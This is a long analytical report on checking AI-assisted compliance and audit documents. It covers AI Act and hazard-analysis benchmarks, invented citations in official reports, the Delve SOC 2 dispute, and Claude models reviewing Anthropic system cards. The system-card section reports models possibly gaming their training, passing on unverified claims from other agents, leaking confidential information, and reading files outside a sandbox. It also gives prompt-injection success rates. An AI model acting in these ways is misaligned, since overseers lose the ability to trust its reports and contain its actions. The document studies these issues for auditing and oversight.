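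When the assistants gave a wrong reference, they often cited the right article but left out the paragraph, or cited a closely related article. For an industrial robot with a built-in AI module, the answer key listed Article 71, on the EU database, but the Pharos Labs assistant cited Article 49, on registration. An auditor who checks only that a cited article exists and concerns the right subject would miss errors like these.

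Some of the failures are debatable. One question was whether a system that merely structures or deduplicates information for an Annex III use is high-risk. The answers failed in 45 of 48 judgements because the criterion required a clear "no" and did not accept "not necessarily". Virgolin and colleagues concede that this may partly reflect the question-writer's preference. The failure was clearer on a question about a contractor that fine-tunes a licensed system and uses it under its own brand to run a gas supply. The answers had to name the duties of both providers and deployers, and they failed this criterion in 39 of 48 judgements. The Pharos Labs assistant, for example, left out the deployer's duties.

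A human reviewer checked 50 of the LLM judge's decisions and agreed with all of them, so the marking probably followed the criteria. But the criteria reflect the law as of 1 May 2026, before the July amendments, and one question still uses the old deadline of 2 August 2026.

### Requirements drawn from real documentation

Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues built TERE4AI, a tool that turns a system's documentation into legal requirements. In a test on real software, it generated 250 requirements for a CV-ranking tool and a medical image segmentation tool. Five AI ethics researchers, none of them lawyers, rated a sample of 37. The majority judged all 37 correct and complete, and 35 clear.

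The experts rated completeness by whether each requirement covered the legal provisions it cited. Nobody checked whether the tool had missed a provision altogether, so an omitted obligation could not lower the score. Five of the 18 sampled requirements for the CV tool named specific code files, which no expert opened. The researchers left a sixth expert out of the main results because that expert's ratings were incomplete. This expert gave low clarity scores to 9 of 17 requirements, while none of the other five did so for more than one of the same 17.

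The results for the checking model, Claude Opus 5.5, are no more informative, because the sample had almost no known faults with which to measure how well it detects errors. The model and the experts' majority both approved all 37 requirements as correct and complete, but a checker that approved everything would have done equally well. On clarity, the model approved both requirements that the majority had marked down and marked down four that the majority had approved. When it screened the requirements inside the tool, it rejected three of the 14 sampled batches, but the majority found no fault with any of the nine requirements sampled from those three.

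### Hazard analyses and safety cases

Carmakers rate hazards under the international standard ISO 26262. Engineers describe what could go wrong and give each event three ratings: severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how easily people could avoid harm). A fixed table converts these ratings into a safety integrity level from A to D, where D has the strictest requirements. Events that need no special safety measures get the label QM, for quality management.

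For *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 such analyses from industrial projects, all about a car that produces drive force when it should not. They tested nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 1,000 of them. Certified engineers had written the original analyses. Two reviewers agreed on about 90% of the ratings and descriptions, and a senior engineer settled the rest.

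The models identified the people at risk almost perfectly. Wu and colleagues also describe the hazard narratives as plausible, but no model averaged above 0.20 out of 1 for reproducing the chain of events in the engineers' account. The models also did poorly at choosing integrity levels. GPT-5.5 had the highest balanced score across the levels, 0.261 out of 1, and chose the right level in 41.5% of cases. Each model ran with two kinds of prompt, making 18 combinations. A simple program with a few fixed rules beat five of these combinations on the integrity level and 13 on controllability.

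The most dangerous mistake is to mark a hazard as QM when it needs an integrity level. The nine models made this mistake in 14.9% of the relevant cases, and in 41.0% when the prompt asked them to write out their reasoning first. For hazards that needed level C, the highest in the dataset, the rate rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. Asking for written reasoning made the ratings worse, although such reasoning may reassure a reviewer.

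Two of the published examples show what the engineers found missing or wrong. In the first, they had described a car on a downhill road hitting a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model wrote that the road was straight and left out the distance, which was in its input. It also left out the slope, but the printed scenario does not mention one, so the model may never have had that fact. In the second, a pedestrian or cyclist was crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that was already slowing down. The engineers rated the situation easy to control, while the model rated it hard to control. That single difference raised the result from the engineers' level B to the model's level D, an error on the cautious side.

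By contrast, *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports high accuracy when models complete parts of a different kind of hazard analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). STPA works from possible losses to hazards, unsafe actions and safety constraints, so it does not depend on the ratings that the models in SAFARI got wrong. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to the AI drafting tools themselves. The hazards it identifies include unlogged model calls and reports emailed with unresolved validation errors. An auditor could ask for the tool's logs to check for both.

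A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. *GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation* (2023) describes an early experiment that compared 32 machine-written cases with two existing ones. Two later assessments of model outputs give qualitative verdicts, not error rates. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) summarises the early GPT-4 results as a moderate success and cites a 2025 comparison that rated model outputs "relatively good" but insufficient for certifying mission-critical systems without human intervention.

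Models can also review safety cases. The test material in *LLMs as Judges* (2025) includes a safety case for a pain-relief pump in which some elements have duplicate identifiers. A competent review should flag this because it breaks a rule of the notation. It is easy to score whether a model catches such a fault, since everyone can agree that the fault is there.

### Why legal judgement is harder to score

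Checking compliance with the AI Act requires interpretation in a way that extracting a test score from a table does not. The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy and an examination of the data for "possible biases". Lawyers call such wording open-textured because it does not settle in advance which cases it covers. One AIReg-Bench rater gave the traffic system 2 for compliance instead of 1 because the data article has few clear-cut requirements, which made it hard to say what the lowest level of compliance would be.

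Trained readers also disagree. Agreement among the AIReg-Bench raters was 0.651, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Much of the disagreement came from one consistently strict rater and one consistently lenient one, and without them the figure was 0.786. Three experts gave one excerpt on risk management scores of 1, 5 and 5. A model that answered 5, the median, was marked as exactly right, even though one expert had thought compliance very unlikely. The TERE4AI experts also disagreed about the legal status of the segmentation tool: three considered it high-risk, one considered it prohibited and one could not tell.

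Marino and colleagues note that no court had yet interpreted the Act when they built their benchmark, and most of the technical standards are still missing, so each study chose its own substitute for a correct answer, such as the median of three raters or one company's answer key. In all these tests, "accuracy" on legal questions therefore means agreement with particular experts at a particular date. *TESSA* (2026), an evaluation of a chat assistant for small firms, used a language model to help prepare the first assessment of the answers. A researcher then reviewed it, and a practising lawyer independently validated the legal points. People who start from a model's draft may overlook its mistakes.

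### Machine-checkable criteria

One reply is to turn the vague terms into tests that a program can run. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, wrote 43 such criteria, mostly for the Act's high-risk requirements. For robustness, the share of attacks that a system must withstand is:

required rate = the higher of (minimum rate) and (claimed rate − tolerated drop)

The claimed rate comes from the provider's technical documentation, and the minimum from a published benchmark or a standard. Suppose the provider claims 95%, tolerates a drop of 3 points and accepts a minimum of 90%. The required rate is then 92%, so a system that withstands 91% of attacks fails. The program records all three inputs with their sources, so an assessor can challenge them. To test for bias, it sends requests that differ only in a demographic detail, such as age, and checks whether any of eight features of the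 replies, such as reading level or amount of hedging, changes significantly.

Paul and Nandy tried the criteria on two company systems that experts had also audited by hand. The program reproduced all eight of the manual findings on an advisory chatbot and all four on a generator of marketing text. The chatbot audit took 18 hours instead of 72, and people spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing failures the program had flagged. One finding was that nobody had updated the chatbot's documentation, even though the company kept rebuilding the collection of texts the chatbot drew on and its rate of hallucinated answers rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. The program detected the first rebuild by comparing digital fingerprints of the collection, without interpreting any prose.

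Someone still has to choose the thresholds, and Paul and Nandy say that theirs rest on expert judgement. They also say that the eight features will miss any bias they do not measure. Providers also have a reason to claim a lower rate, because under the formula this makes the test easier until the minimum applies. Some criteria check only that a record exists. For example, the program verifies that the supplier of the underlying model has published a machine-readable summary of its training data, but this does not establish that the summary is true.

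The criteria also leave out organisational duties, such as quality management, and risk classification, which Paul and Nandy treat as a legal judgement. If a provider wrongly classes a system as low-risk, the system could therefore escape the high-risk tests. Paul and Nandy name "misplaced confidence" as the main risk of their approach, since a pass covers only the criteria and thresholds written into the program.

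## Failures found in published reports and compliance files

The tests described so far used drafts that nobody relied on. Errors have also reached documents that governments and companies published or acted on, and those cases give some idea of which mistakes get past human review. The cases below cover consultants' reports, a government funding notice and security audits. Readers depend on these documents, as they do on model cards and AI Act files, for evidence they cannot easily collect themselves.

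### Invented sources

In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report on its use of automated penalties in the welfare system, which it had commissioned from the consultancy Deloitte for A$440,000. In October the Associated Press reported that Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, had found up to 20 errors in the report. The first he noticed was a reference to a nonexistent book, attributed to a law professor at his university, whose title did not suit the professor's field. Deloitte had also cited other nonexistent works and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

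The department then posted a corrected version without the invented material. In that version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft service that provides OpenAI's models. Deloitte also agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, but it did not answer the Associated Press's question about whether AI had produced the errors. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. Even if so, an auditor should ask what a recommendation was based on if removing its references did not change it.

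On 12 June the following year, Hale (2026) reported in *A major KPMG report on AI* that KPMG, another large consultancy, had published a document containing many AI hallucinations. Hale also relayed a warning from GPTZero that invented citations are becoming more common. GPTZero sells software for detecting AI-written text, so it has a commercial interest in finding such errors, but anyone can look up a citation to check that it exists. Determining whether a model invented it would probably require KPMG's drafting records.

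A court has considered a similar problem in the United States. In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued funding notices for its Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program that required every grantee to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how a healthy body works. HHS cited seven studies on the subject. Two counties and two non-profit organisations sued, and one of their lawyers, Kate Talmor, looked up the citations. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) sets out the results from Talmor's sworn declaration:

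- Two of the articles did not exist.
- Three had real authors but the wrong journals. The authors had published articles with similar titles elsewhere, and those did not support HHS's claims. One was about sexually transmitted infections in adults with multiple partners, and HHS had cited it on the decisions of adolescents.
- Talmor did not challenge the other two.

In an opinion of 19 August, Judge Christopher Cooper wrote that the cited studies "appear either not to exist or not to support" the claims, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He was drawing an inference from the kind of error and did not find that a model wrote the notices. Crosscheck overstates the problem when it says that five of the citations "were not real", since only two were wholly invented. The case was still open on 1 September, and HHS had not appealed.

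The notice's own text also gave readers good reason to look up the studies. By law, 75% of the programme's money must go to copying programmes that rigorous evaluation has proven effective, so HHS needed evidence that body literacy worked. Yet HHS acknowledged in the same notice a "near absence of body literacy education standards nationwide".

### Why these are the errors people find

False citations are unusually easy to detect because anyone can look up a title in a library catalogue, without access to the organisation's files. If Deloitte's consultants had omitted an awkward finding, Rudge could hardly have discovered it from the published text. Known cases therefore probably overrepresent invented sources relative to omissions. Omissions were common in the MetaGAI benchmark, where researchers could look for them.

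Such cases also don't provide an error rate. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five incidents in which AI-generated text or citations got into official or semi-official documents. Those five could be most of the incidents or a tiny fraction, because nobody knows how many official documents staff wrote with AI or how many of those anyone checked. Journalists usually lack both numbers, though a developer that records every correction to its system cards may have them.

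It is also often unclear whether a person or a model made the error. People cited the wrong journal before language models existed, so three of the five faults in the HHS notices could be ordinary carelessness, though the two invented studies are harder to explain that way. In Deloitte's case, the disclosure shows that staff used a model while preparing the report, but not that the model wrote the false footnotes.

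### The accusation against Delve

There is also a dispute over Delve, an American start-up that sells software for preparing security audits. Many of its customers want a SOC 2 report, in which a firm of licensed accountants gives an opinion on how a company protects data. A Type I report covers the design of the company's safeguards, called controls, on a single date, while a Type II report covers whether the controls worked over a period, often three months for Delve's customers. The company being audited describes its systems and lists its controls, but the accountants have to devise the tests, carry them out and write the conclusions themselves.

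In late December 2025, several hundred Delve customers received an anonymous email warning that a company spreadsheet with links to their confidential draft reports was open to the public. A longer accusation followed on 18 March 2026, according to Sherry's *The Delve scandal*. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026), writing as a former customer, alleged that the company wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that audit firms signed them without checking.

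DeepDelver counted 575 leaked files, including 494 SOC 2 reports, 259 of them Type II. One sentence about security software appeared in 493 of the 494 reports, and 492 contained the same grammatical mistake. These counts cover selected sentences and do not mean the reports were identical throughout. According to DeepDelver, each customer supplied a signature, a short company description, a network diagram and an organisation chart, and the rest came from Delve's master template. One company, Duos Edge, had written its own detailed account of its systems, but its report still had the same tests and conclusions as the others.

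Some customers' drafts contained the auditor's opinion, the tests and the results before the customers had provided their description, diagram or signature. In one row of the spreadsheet, someone had typed "g" in almost every field, apparently as a trial, and the software had turned the row into a draft that included an independent auditor's report. Another draft had the audit firm Accorian on its cover but the licence number of a different firm, Accorp, below the opinion.

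All 259 Type II reports contain the same explanation for not testing the incident-response control, with the same missing verb: "there no security incidents reported during the engagement". According to these reports, no customer had significant changes in key staff or lost a client of its own. The conclusion for a control requiring cyber insurance was also that there had been no incidents, which doesn't show whether the company was insured.

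### Delve's denial and the aftermath

In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve denied issuing audit reports. It said that its software gathers information and provides a draft for customers to edit, and that independent, licensed auditors then test the controls and issue the final report. It also said that the auditors supply the templates, and that similar wording is normal because many customers adopt a standard set of controls. In a statement that Infinity Compliance reproduces, Delve said "We have never signed an audit report" and compared itself to tax preparation software.

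This explains how two companies can legitimately have the same list of controls, and even the same description of a common practice, but not why a draft would contain test results before the customer had described its systems. Tax software fills in the taxpayer's form but doesn't write the tax inspector's decision. Delve's defence therefore depends on what the auditors did with the prepared text. DeepDelver compared some drafts with the final reports, and for a company called Ziina the only difference was the auditor's digital signature. The auditor may have run the tests and found that the prepared wording was correct, in which case the audit firm should have separate records of those tests for each customer.

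Delve also changed its position on the similarity between audit reports. DeepDelver quotes an article, published after the December email, in which Delve claimed that "no two audit reports are the same". By March, Delve was calling the overlap "expected".

In April, Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, apologised to customers in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* and conceded that the company had fallen short of its own standards while growing quickly. Kaushik blamed the posts on a cyberattack by someone who had bought the product under false pretences, and said that they mixed fabricated claims with data taken out of context. But Kaushik called the leaked file "our audit tracking spreadsheet", so both sides agree that it came from Delve. The company offered free re-audits, dropped some audit firms and halted all automation involved in audit workflows. It might have taken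 these steps because it had found serious faults or because it needed to reassure its customers.

The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory. Accorp publicly denied any affiliation with Delve, according to Development Corporate, although Accorp's licence number was in the leaked drafts.

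None of this is a finding by a court, a regulator or an independent auditor. One lawsuit over a data breach at Mercor, a company that hires contractors to train AI, names Delve as a defendant, according to a news report reposted by ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle. The complaint refers to the whistleblower's account, so the suit does not independently confirm that account. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) does not independently confirm it either. It gives the figures of 493 and 259 as the results of a textual analysis without mentioning that the accuser did the analysis. Anyone can check the shared text by repeating the counts on the files DeepDelver posted, but the accusation of fraud remains unproven. The re-audits could provide much better evidence if the new auditors published how many of the old conclusions they had to change.

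### Templates and language models

DeepDelver attributes the drafts to a script that inserted each customer's details into a master document, not to a language model. The article describes the product as "practically devoid of any real AI". Much of the evidence fits that explanation. Customers on different cloud services had the same paragraphs about their networks, with only the provider's name changed. In early August 2025 someone added the word "The" to the start of one sentence, and every later report had it. Some cells of the spreadsheet contained ordinary programming error messages. A language model that wrote 259 reports separately would normally vary its wording, so the same missing verb in every one is a strong sign of copying. A model could still have written the original template, but nothing in the files establishes this.

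An auditor can find a mistake in a template by comparing a few files, because the mistake recurs in every file. A model that writes each file afresh may make a different mistake each time, in fluent text that suits the customer. Comparing files would not reveal these mistakes, so the auditor has to look for them in another way. The AIReg-Bench documents about fictional systems, with their precise invented figures, would probably have passed a check for repeated text.

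One part of DeepDelver's account concerns AI answers to a security questionnaire, which companies often send a supplier before buying from it. Delve's AI tool answered about 70% of one for DeepDelver's employer, relying on policies that the employer had adopted from Delve's templates but not put into practice. According to its answers, the company managed its devices centrally, had paid for and received a 200-hour penetration test (a simulated attack), and regularly practised restoring its backups. DeepDelver says that dozens of such answers were false. They matched the policies but not what the company actually did. Kaushik cites the same 70% in defence of Delve's AI, but the figure is the share of questions the tool answered, not the share it answered correctly.

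### Could 259 clean reports be a coincidence?

Suppose that each customer independently had a 5% chance of a reportable security incident during its audit period. Each then had a 95% chance of a clean report, and the probability that all 259 were clean is:

0.95^259 ≈ 0.0000017, or about 1.7 in a million

The 5% is only an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Chance of an incident at each customer | Probability of 259 clean reports |
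|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 in 4 |
| 1% | 1 in 14 |
| 2% | 1 in 190 |
| 5% | 1 in 590,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 710 billion |

A small software company might have a 1% or lower chance of a security incident over three months, especially if it counts only serious breaches. The lack of incidents is therefore weak evidence on its own, and DeepDelver accepts that it could be genuine. Luck explains the other identical conclusions much less well, because companies often lose clients and replace senior staff. Even if only 10% of Delve's customers lost a client in a typical audit period, the last row of the table would apply.

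The calculation also assumes that the customers' results are independent, which is doubtful. The customers used the same platform and mostly the same audit firms, which may have applied the same narrow definition of an incident. Many also relied on the same few cloud providers, so a single failure could have affected a large number of them at once. When results are linked, multiplying 259 separate probabilities can make a clean set look far less likely than it is. If all 259 conclusions came from one sentence in a template, they amount to a single observation.

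The number of customers may also be below 259, because the spreadsheet contained trial entries and at least one company with several drafts. This matters less, because with 230 customers and a 5% chance each, the probability would still be only about 7.5 in a million.

A very small probability is evidence that at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but it does not show whether the error is in the 5% rate, the independence or the assumption that someone assessed each customer individually. Given the missing verb, copying is the most likely explanation, but copying alone does not prove fraud. An auditor might start from default wording and change it only when a test finds something. One can distinguish the two by reading the final report of a customer that had a known incident, or lost a client, during its audit period. If the default sentence is still there, nobody corrected it for that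 customer.

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), whose standards govern SOC 2 audits, now asks its reviewers to look for this kind of uniformity. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes the guidance, which dates from May 2026 and does not name Delve. When a reviewer sees warning signs, such as an implausibly fast audit, the review team may compare several SOC 2 engagements, often about five, with one another and with the previous year's reports. Audits do not meet professional standards if their reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because nobody designed them around each client's risks. The team also looks for identical control designs, so Delve's argument that customers share a standard set of controls may not satisfy a reviewer.

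The institute also warns accountants, in Journal of Accountancy's *SOC Engagements* (2026), that a contract with a software provider can threaten their independence if it limits their freedom to set the scope, obtain evidence or report deficiencies. An outsider would need to see the contract to check for that. Comparing the reports is much simpler. A sample of five would have been enough here because all 259 Type II drafts had the same conclusions, but finding rarer faults takes a larger sample.

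## One developer's record of models reviewing its system cards

The model card benchmarks did not include internal records, so they could not measure what developers leave out of their documents. Several times in 2026, before publishing a system card, Anthropic had a Claude model compare one section of the draft with internal staff discussions and write an opinion for publication. These reviews give some evidence of what a model can find in a developer's own document. At the front of its cards, Anthropic also lists later corrections, which show some of the errors that reached readers.

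### How the review works

The model reviews the alignment assessment, the section in which Anthropic reports whether a new model deceives people, pursues hidden goals, helps with misuse or undermines human oversight. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published on 28 May, prints the full prompt, and the later cards repeat it almost word for word. The procedure has four steps:

1. A Claude model receives a near-final draft of the section. It can also read many of the company's channels on Slack, a workplace chat service, including most of the discussion of the assessment, and can direct other AI agents to look things up.
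2. It compares the draft with those discussions. The prompt asks about material misrepresentations, missing concerns and other important shortcomings, and tells the model not to search for minor typos or mistakes.
3. It writes a short opinion for publication. The opinion must not reveal commercially sensitive information, draw undue attention to ways of misusing the model, or make claims that the company cannot substantiate.
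4. Anthropic prints the opinion in the card, usually with a reply.

Checking a system card for misrepresentations is a form of vouching, and checking it for missing concerns is a form of tracing. The reviewer acts as an LLM judge of a text about another model, so its opinion is not a self-report, though even the reviewer can confuse the two. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published on 9 June, includes a review by an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which wrote that it had assessed what the company knew about "my alignment properties". Anthropic printed the sentence unchanged and pointed out the mistake in the caption. Unlike in most published documents, readers here know that a model wrote the faulty sentence.

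### What the reviews flagged

The table covers six reviews in order of publication. Fable and Mythos models with the same number are one underlying model with different safeguards.

| Card | Reviewer | Points raised | Published response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview | Time pressure; open questions about the model's awareness of being tested; less evidence from internal use than for some earlier models | Broad agreement |
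| Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | No specific test for gaming of training; related findings on early stopping not clearly connected; one claim that staff should confirm for the released version | Agreement that the first point needs better measurements |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | No account of every problem fixed during development; some detail withheld as commercially sensitive; no reasons for regressions that staff had expected | Review called reasonable, but slightly too warm |
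| Sonnet 5 | Mythos Preview | A pattern of shortcutting approvals; more regressions than the prose conveyed; one softened wording; a missing caveat that would have favoured the model | A note on how the review changed |
| Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Unverified claims passed on from other agents; understated measurements of confident claims later retracted; inconsistencies between summary and body | Revisions, and plans for new tests |
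| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5 | Two incidents covered only in aggregate; one borderline result left out; an incomplete list of blind spots | An explanation for each |

The Opus 4.7 row is based on a secondary account by allthings.how, and the other rows are based on the cards. In all five reviews from Opus 4.8 onward, the model judged the section accurate overall and reported no material misrepresentation. Almost all of the points it raised were about omissions or emphasis. An outsider reading the finished card could hardly have found them, because the evidence was in internal discussions.

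The reviewer had the clearest effect on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published on 24 July. Mythos 5 pointed out that the draft did not discuss how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other AI agents. Internal reports suggested that Opus 5 can pass these agents' claims on to users without verifying them. Mythos 5 also judged that the draft understated internal measurements of how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them. Anthropic said it planned to analyse settings with several agents and to develop new measures of overconfidence.

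According to the printed review, which is credited to Mythos 5, the company also revised the draft in response. Mythos 5 could have checked the revisions only if it saw a later draft. The company does not list them beside the review, so readers have to find them themselves. The published section on pilot use lists "theatrical retractions" of overconfident claims first among the themes from internal users, but gives no figure for how often they happened. Since the reviewer's complaint was about quantified measurements, the revision seems to have addressed the complaint only in part.

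The Opus 4.8 card includes one of the reviewer's caveats beside the review but omits it from the summary of findings. During training, Opus 4.8 had increasingly speculated about how its answers would be graded. The reviewer, Mythos Preview, wrote that the draft should acknowledge more clearly that no evaluation specifically tested whether the model games its training. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally report better measurements, but it still says in the published summary that the trend did not lead to more unwanted outward behaviour, which is a stronger conclusion than the evidence supports.

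Anthropic defended its omissions in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September. It needed an outside partner's approval to describe the two incidents, and it considered neither as concerning as a related one it did report. It left out the borderline result because the difference was within statistical noise. These are reasonable grounds, but readers cannot judge the two incidents for themselves.

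Anthropic's reply on blind spots is less convincing. Mythos 5 had mentioned that the test scenarios thinly covered certain rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic answered that some behaviours are so rare that no feasible number of tests could characterise them. That may be true, but writing more scenarios in which the behaviours could occur would at least improve the coverage.

### How independent the reviewer was

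In a note added to the prompt, Anthropic asks the reviewer to avoid earlier reviews and names places where it might come across them. The company says that without the note, Claude found its earlier review of the Opus 4.7 section and produced a very similar one "rather than working from scratch". The Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 cards report the same problem.

Several similar favourable reviews may therefore be weaker evidence than the same number of independent reviews. The note reduces this risk but does not remove it, because it is a request and the reviewer may still have access to the old reviews. Blocking that access would be a stronger safeguard. The prompt may also influence the verdict. It states that the company wants the section to be "a broadly accurate summary", and the Opus 4.8 review calls it "a broadly accurate and candid summary". The section may well have been accurate, so the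 similar wording does not prove bias, but a neutral prompt would have avoided the doubt.

A person also influenced one of the reviews. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5, published on 30 June, contains a version that Mythos Preview revised after a brief conversation with a human about what the section should cover. According to the caption, the original had raised two further concerns:

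- The section did not mention two regressions on guidelines for messages to suicidal users. Anthropic has historically treated this subject as outside the alignment section, and the card has a separate section on suicide and self-harm.
- The section said too little about the model leaking confidential information unprompted during the automated tests. Mythos Preview investigated further and decided that the overall rate had not increased compared with previous models.

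Financial auditors also discuss draft findings with managers and drop any that prove mistaken. The caption is useful because it names the withdrawn concerns and gives a reason for each. But the second reason only partly addresses the concern, because a model can leak confidential information as often as its predecessor and still leak it often enough to deserve discussion.

Without a transcript, an outsider cannot tell whether the human supplied a missing fact or simply objected. In the regenold tests of legal assistants, a user's objection made some systems' answers better and others' worse. Mythos Preview may be less easily swayed than most models, since in Anthropic's tests it was among the recent Claude models least likely to give way when a user insisted on something false.

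The published opinion also leaves out some of what the reviewer wrote. In its reply to the June review of Mythos 5, Anthropic said the tone was warmer than merited by "the list of candidate concerns" that the model had supplied with it, but the company did not print that list beside the review. An auditor should ask for the list and for the original Sonnet 5 review, because the unpublished material may contain more findings than the polished summary.

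### Corrections after publication

Anthropic's changelogs record mistakes that survived the company's checks. Most fit the kinds of error introduced earlier:

| Kind of error | Card | What Anthropic corrected |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The executive summary gave alignment risk as "low", while the body gave "very low" |
| False statement | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The text described a grading change that the published BenchCAD runs had not yet used |
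| False statement | Opus 4.8 | The text gave a limit of one million tokens (units of text) where the budget was unlimited |
| Misattribution | Mythos Preview | A quotation credited to Mythos Preview came from Opus 4.6 |
| Misattribution | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Figures in three sections carried the name Mythos instead of Fable |
| Outdated statement | Mythos Preview | Findings from Eleos AI Research did not match the latest version of its report |
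| Omission | Opus 4.5 | The card did not make clear that Anthropic had continued not to train on the model's written reasoning |

Anthropic removed the misattributed quotation on 8 April 2026. A quotation is easy to check against its source transcript if the transcript records which model produced it. A reader without that transcript has almost no way to notice the error.

Both of the conflicting risk levels were in the same document, so a reader could find the conflict without internal evidence. It stayed there for 16 days, until 25 June. The error made the model sound riskier than the company believed it was, so it was probably not an attempt to reassure readers. A program or a model could have caught it by listing every risk level in the card and comparing them.

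The BenchCAD mistake is harder to detect from the card because the description of the grading could be plausible, and even correct for the next set of runs. An auditor would have to compare the description with the version of the grading software that produced the published scores. The correction also contains a small error. Anthropic places the BenchCAD description in section 8.15.4, but the contents page lists that section as the method for tests with several agents and puts BenchCAD in 8.16.4.

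The cards do not state whether a person or a model wrote any of the faulty passages, so the corrections can't show how often Claude makes such mistakes. The number of corrections is also a poor measure of the cards' accuracy, because a developer that checks more carefully will publish more of them.

In the Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 changelogs, none of the corrections that cite a section concern the alignment assessment, which is the part a model had reviewed. This is at best weak evidence that the reviews work. Staff may have checked that section more carefully, and readers can spot errors in a benchmark table more easily than an omitted concern. The reviewer's instructions also steered it away from small mistakes. Even so, Mythos 5 found inconsistencies between the summary and the body of the Opus 5 assessment, similar to the one in the June executive summary, which a review of the whole card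 might also have caught.

Errors also came from outside testers. Gray Swan, a security company, measures how often hidden instructions in a web page or file can take control of an AI agent. Some of its tests labelled "without thinking" had let the newer Claude models reason before answering, because a default setting had changed. In July Anthropic reported that 0.39% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in the computer-use test without thinking. In September, after the fix, it reported 3.57%, about nine times as high. Some of the difference may be because the September tests also counted answers from older models that take over certain requests. A reviewer comparing the July text with Gray Swan's original results would not have found the error.

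### The estimate that Claude led 26% of the work

Anthropic also uses its models to measure how much of the company's work they do. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude had led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The paper proposes public indicators of how fast AI is advancing inside the leading companies.

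The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes how Anthropic measured automation in its internal AI research and development in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels, 378 of them at the most detailed. Claude then investigated how the tasks were done and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model rated the degree of automation on a scale from AL0 to AL5, devised by the research group Epoch AI. At AL4, AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while people only supervise, and at AL5 it works entirely alone. None of the measured work reached AL5, but AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

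The raters had records to work from, so the estimate is better supported than a model's unaided account of itself. But Claude models were still judging Claude's contribution, and the result depends on where they drew the line between collaborating and leading. If the 378 detailed categories counted equally, 26% would be about 98 of them, and moving 20 across the line would change the result by about five percentage points. The rise since February also does not show how much more Claude contributed, because a modest improvement could push many tasks over the line.

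People could test the estimate by rating a random sample of the tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators embedded in the company monitor such metrics. The non-profit evaluator METR studied a related question, how much AI is speeding up the company's research, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose this and to say whether its findings depended on redacted information, so readers know where the public evidence is incomplete.

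### Shared blind spots

Two Claude models may miss the same fault because they were trained on similar data with similar methods. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated reviewers.

The objection is especially strong here because Claude models also produce much of the evidence for the cards. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview judged the transcripts in Sonnet 5's main automated behaviour test and then reviewed the section that reported the scores. For the Opus 4.8 card, Opus 4.7 summarised several hundred thousand training transcripts and rated the summaries for surprising or concerning behaviour. Researchers read some of the summaries and transcripts but could not have read them all, so anything important that Opus 4.7 left out of a summary might never have reached the Slack discussions that the reviewer used for comparison.

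Anthropic has tested for one form of family bias by telling a model that Claude wrote a transcript and measuring whether the grade improves. *Section 4b*, an online summary of part of the Mythos Preview card, reports an effect of under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. The effect was larger for Haiku 4.5, an earlier and smaller model. More recently, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded slightly more leniently when told that Claude was the author. It was the first model since Opus 4.7 to show this bias.

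These results answer only part of the objection. They suggest that Mythos Preview did not favour a text much because of its label, but an impartial model can still miss the same faults as other Claude models. To measure that, researchers would need to give the same faulty documents to Claude models and to models from other companies, then compare which faults each missed. Letting a competitor's model read internal discussions would raise confidentiality problems, though Anthropic could run a downloadable model on its own computers.

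Another reply is that the cards also rely on staff, who read transcripts, and on outside bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, which run their own tests. A partner found that Fable 5.1 had read files outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, in one of thousands of trials. The partner then searched its older results and found that Fable 5 had done the same. A reviewer comparing a draft with internal discussions could not have found the earlier case, because nobody had noticed it yet.

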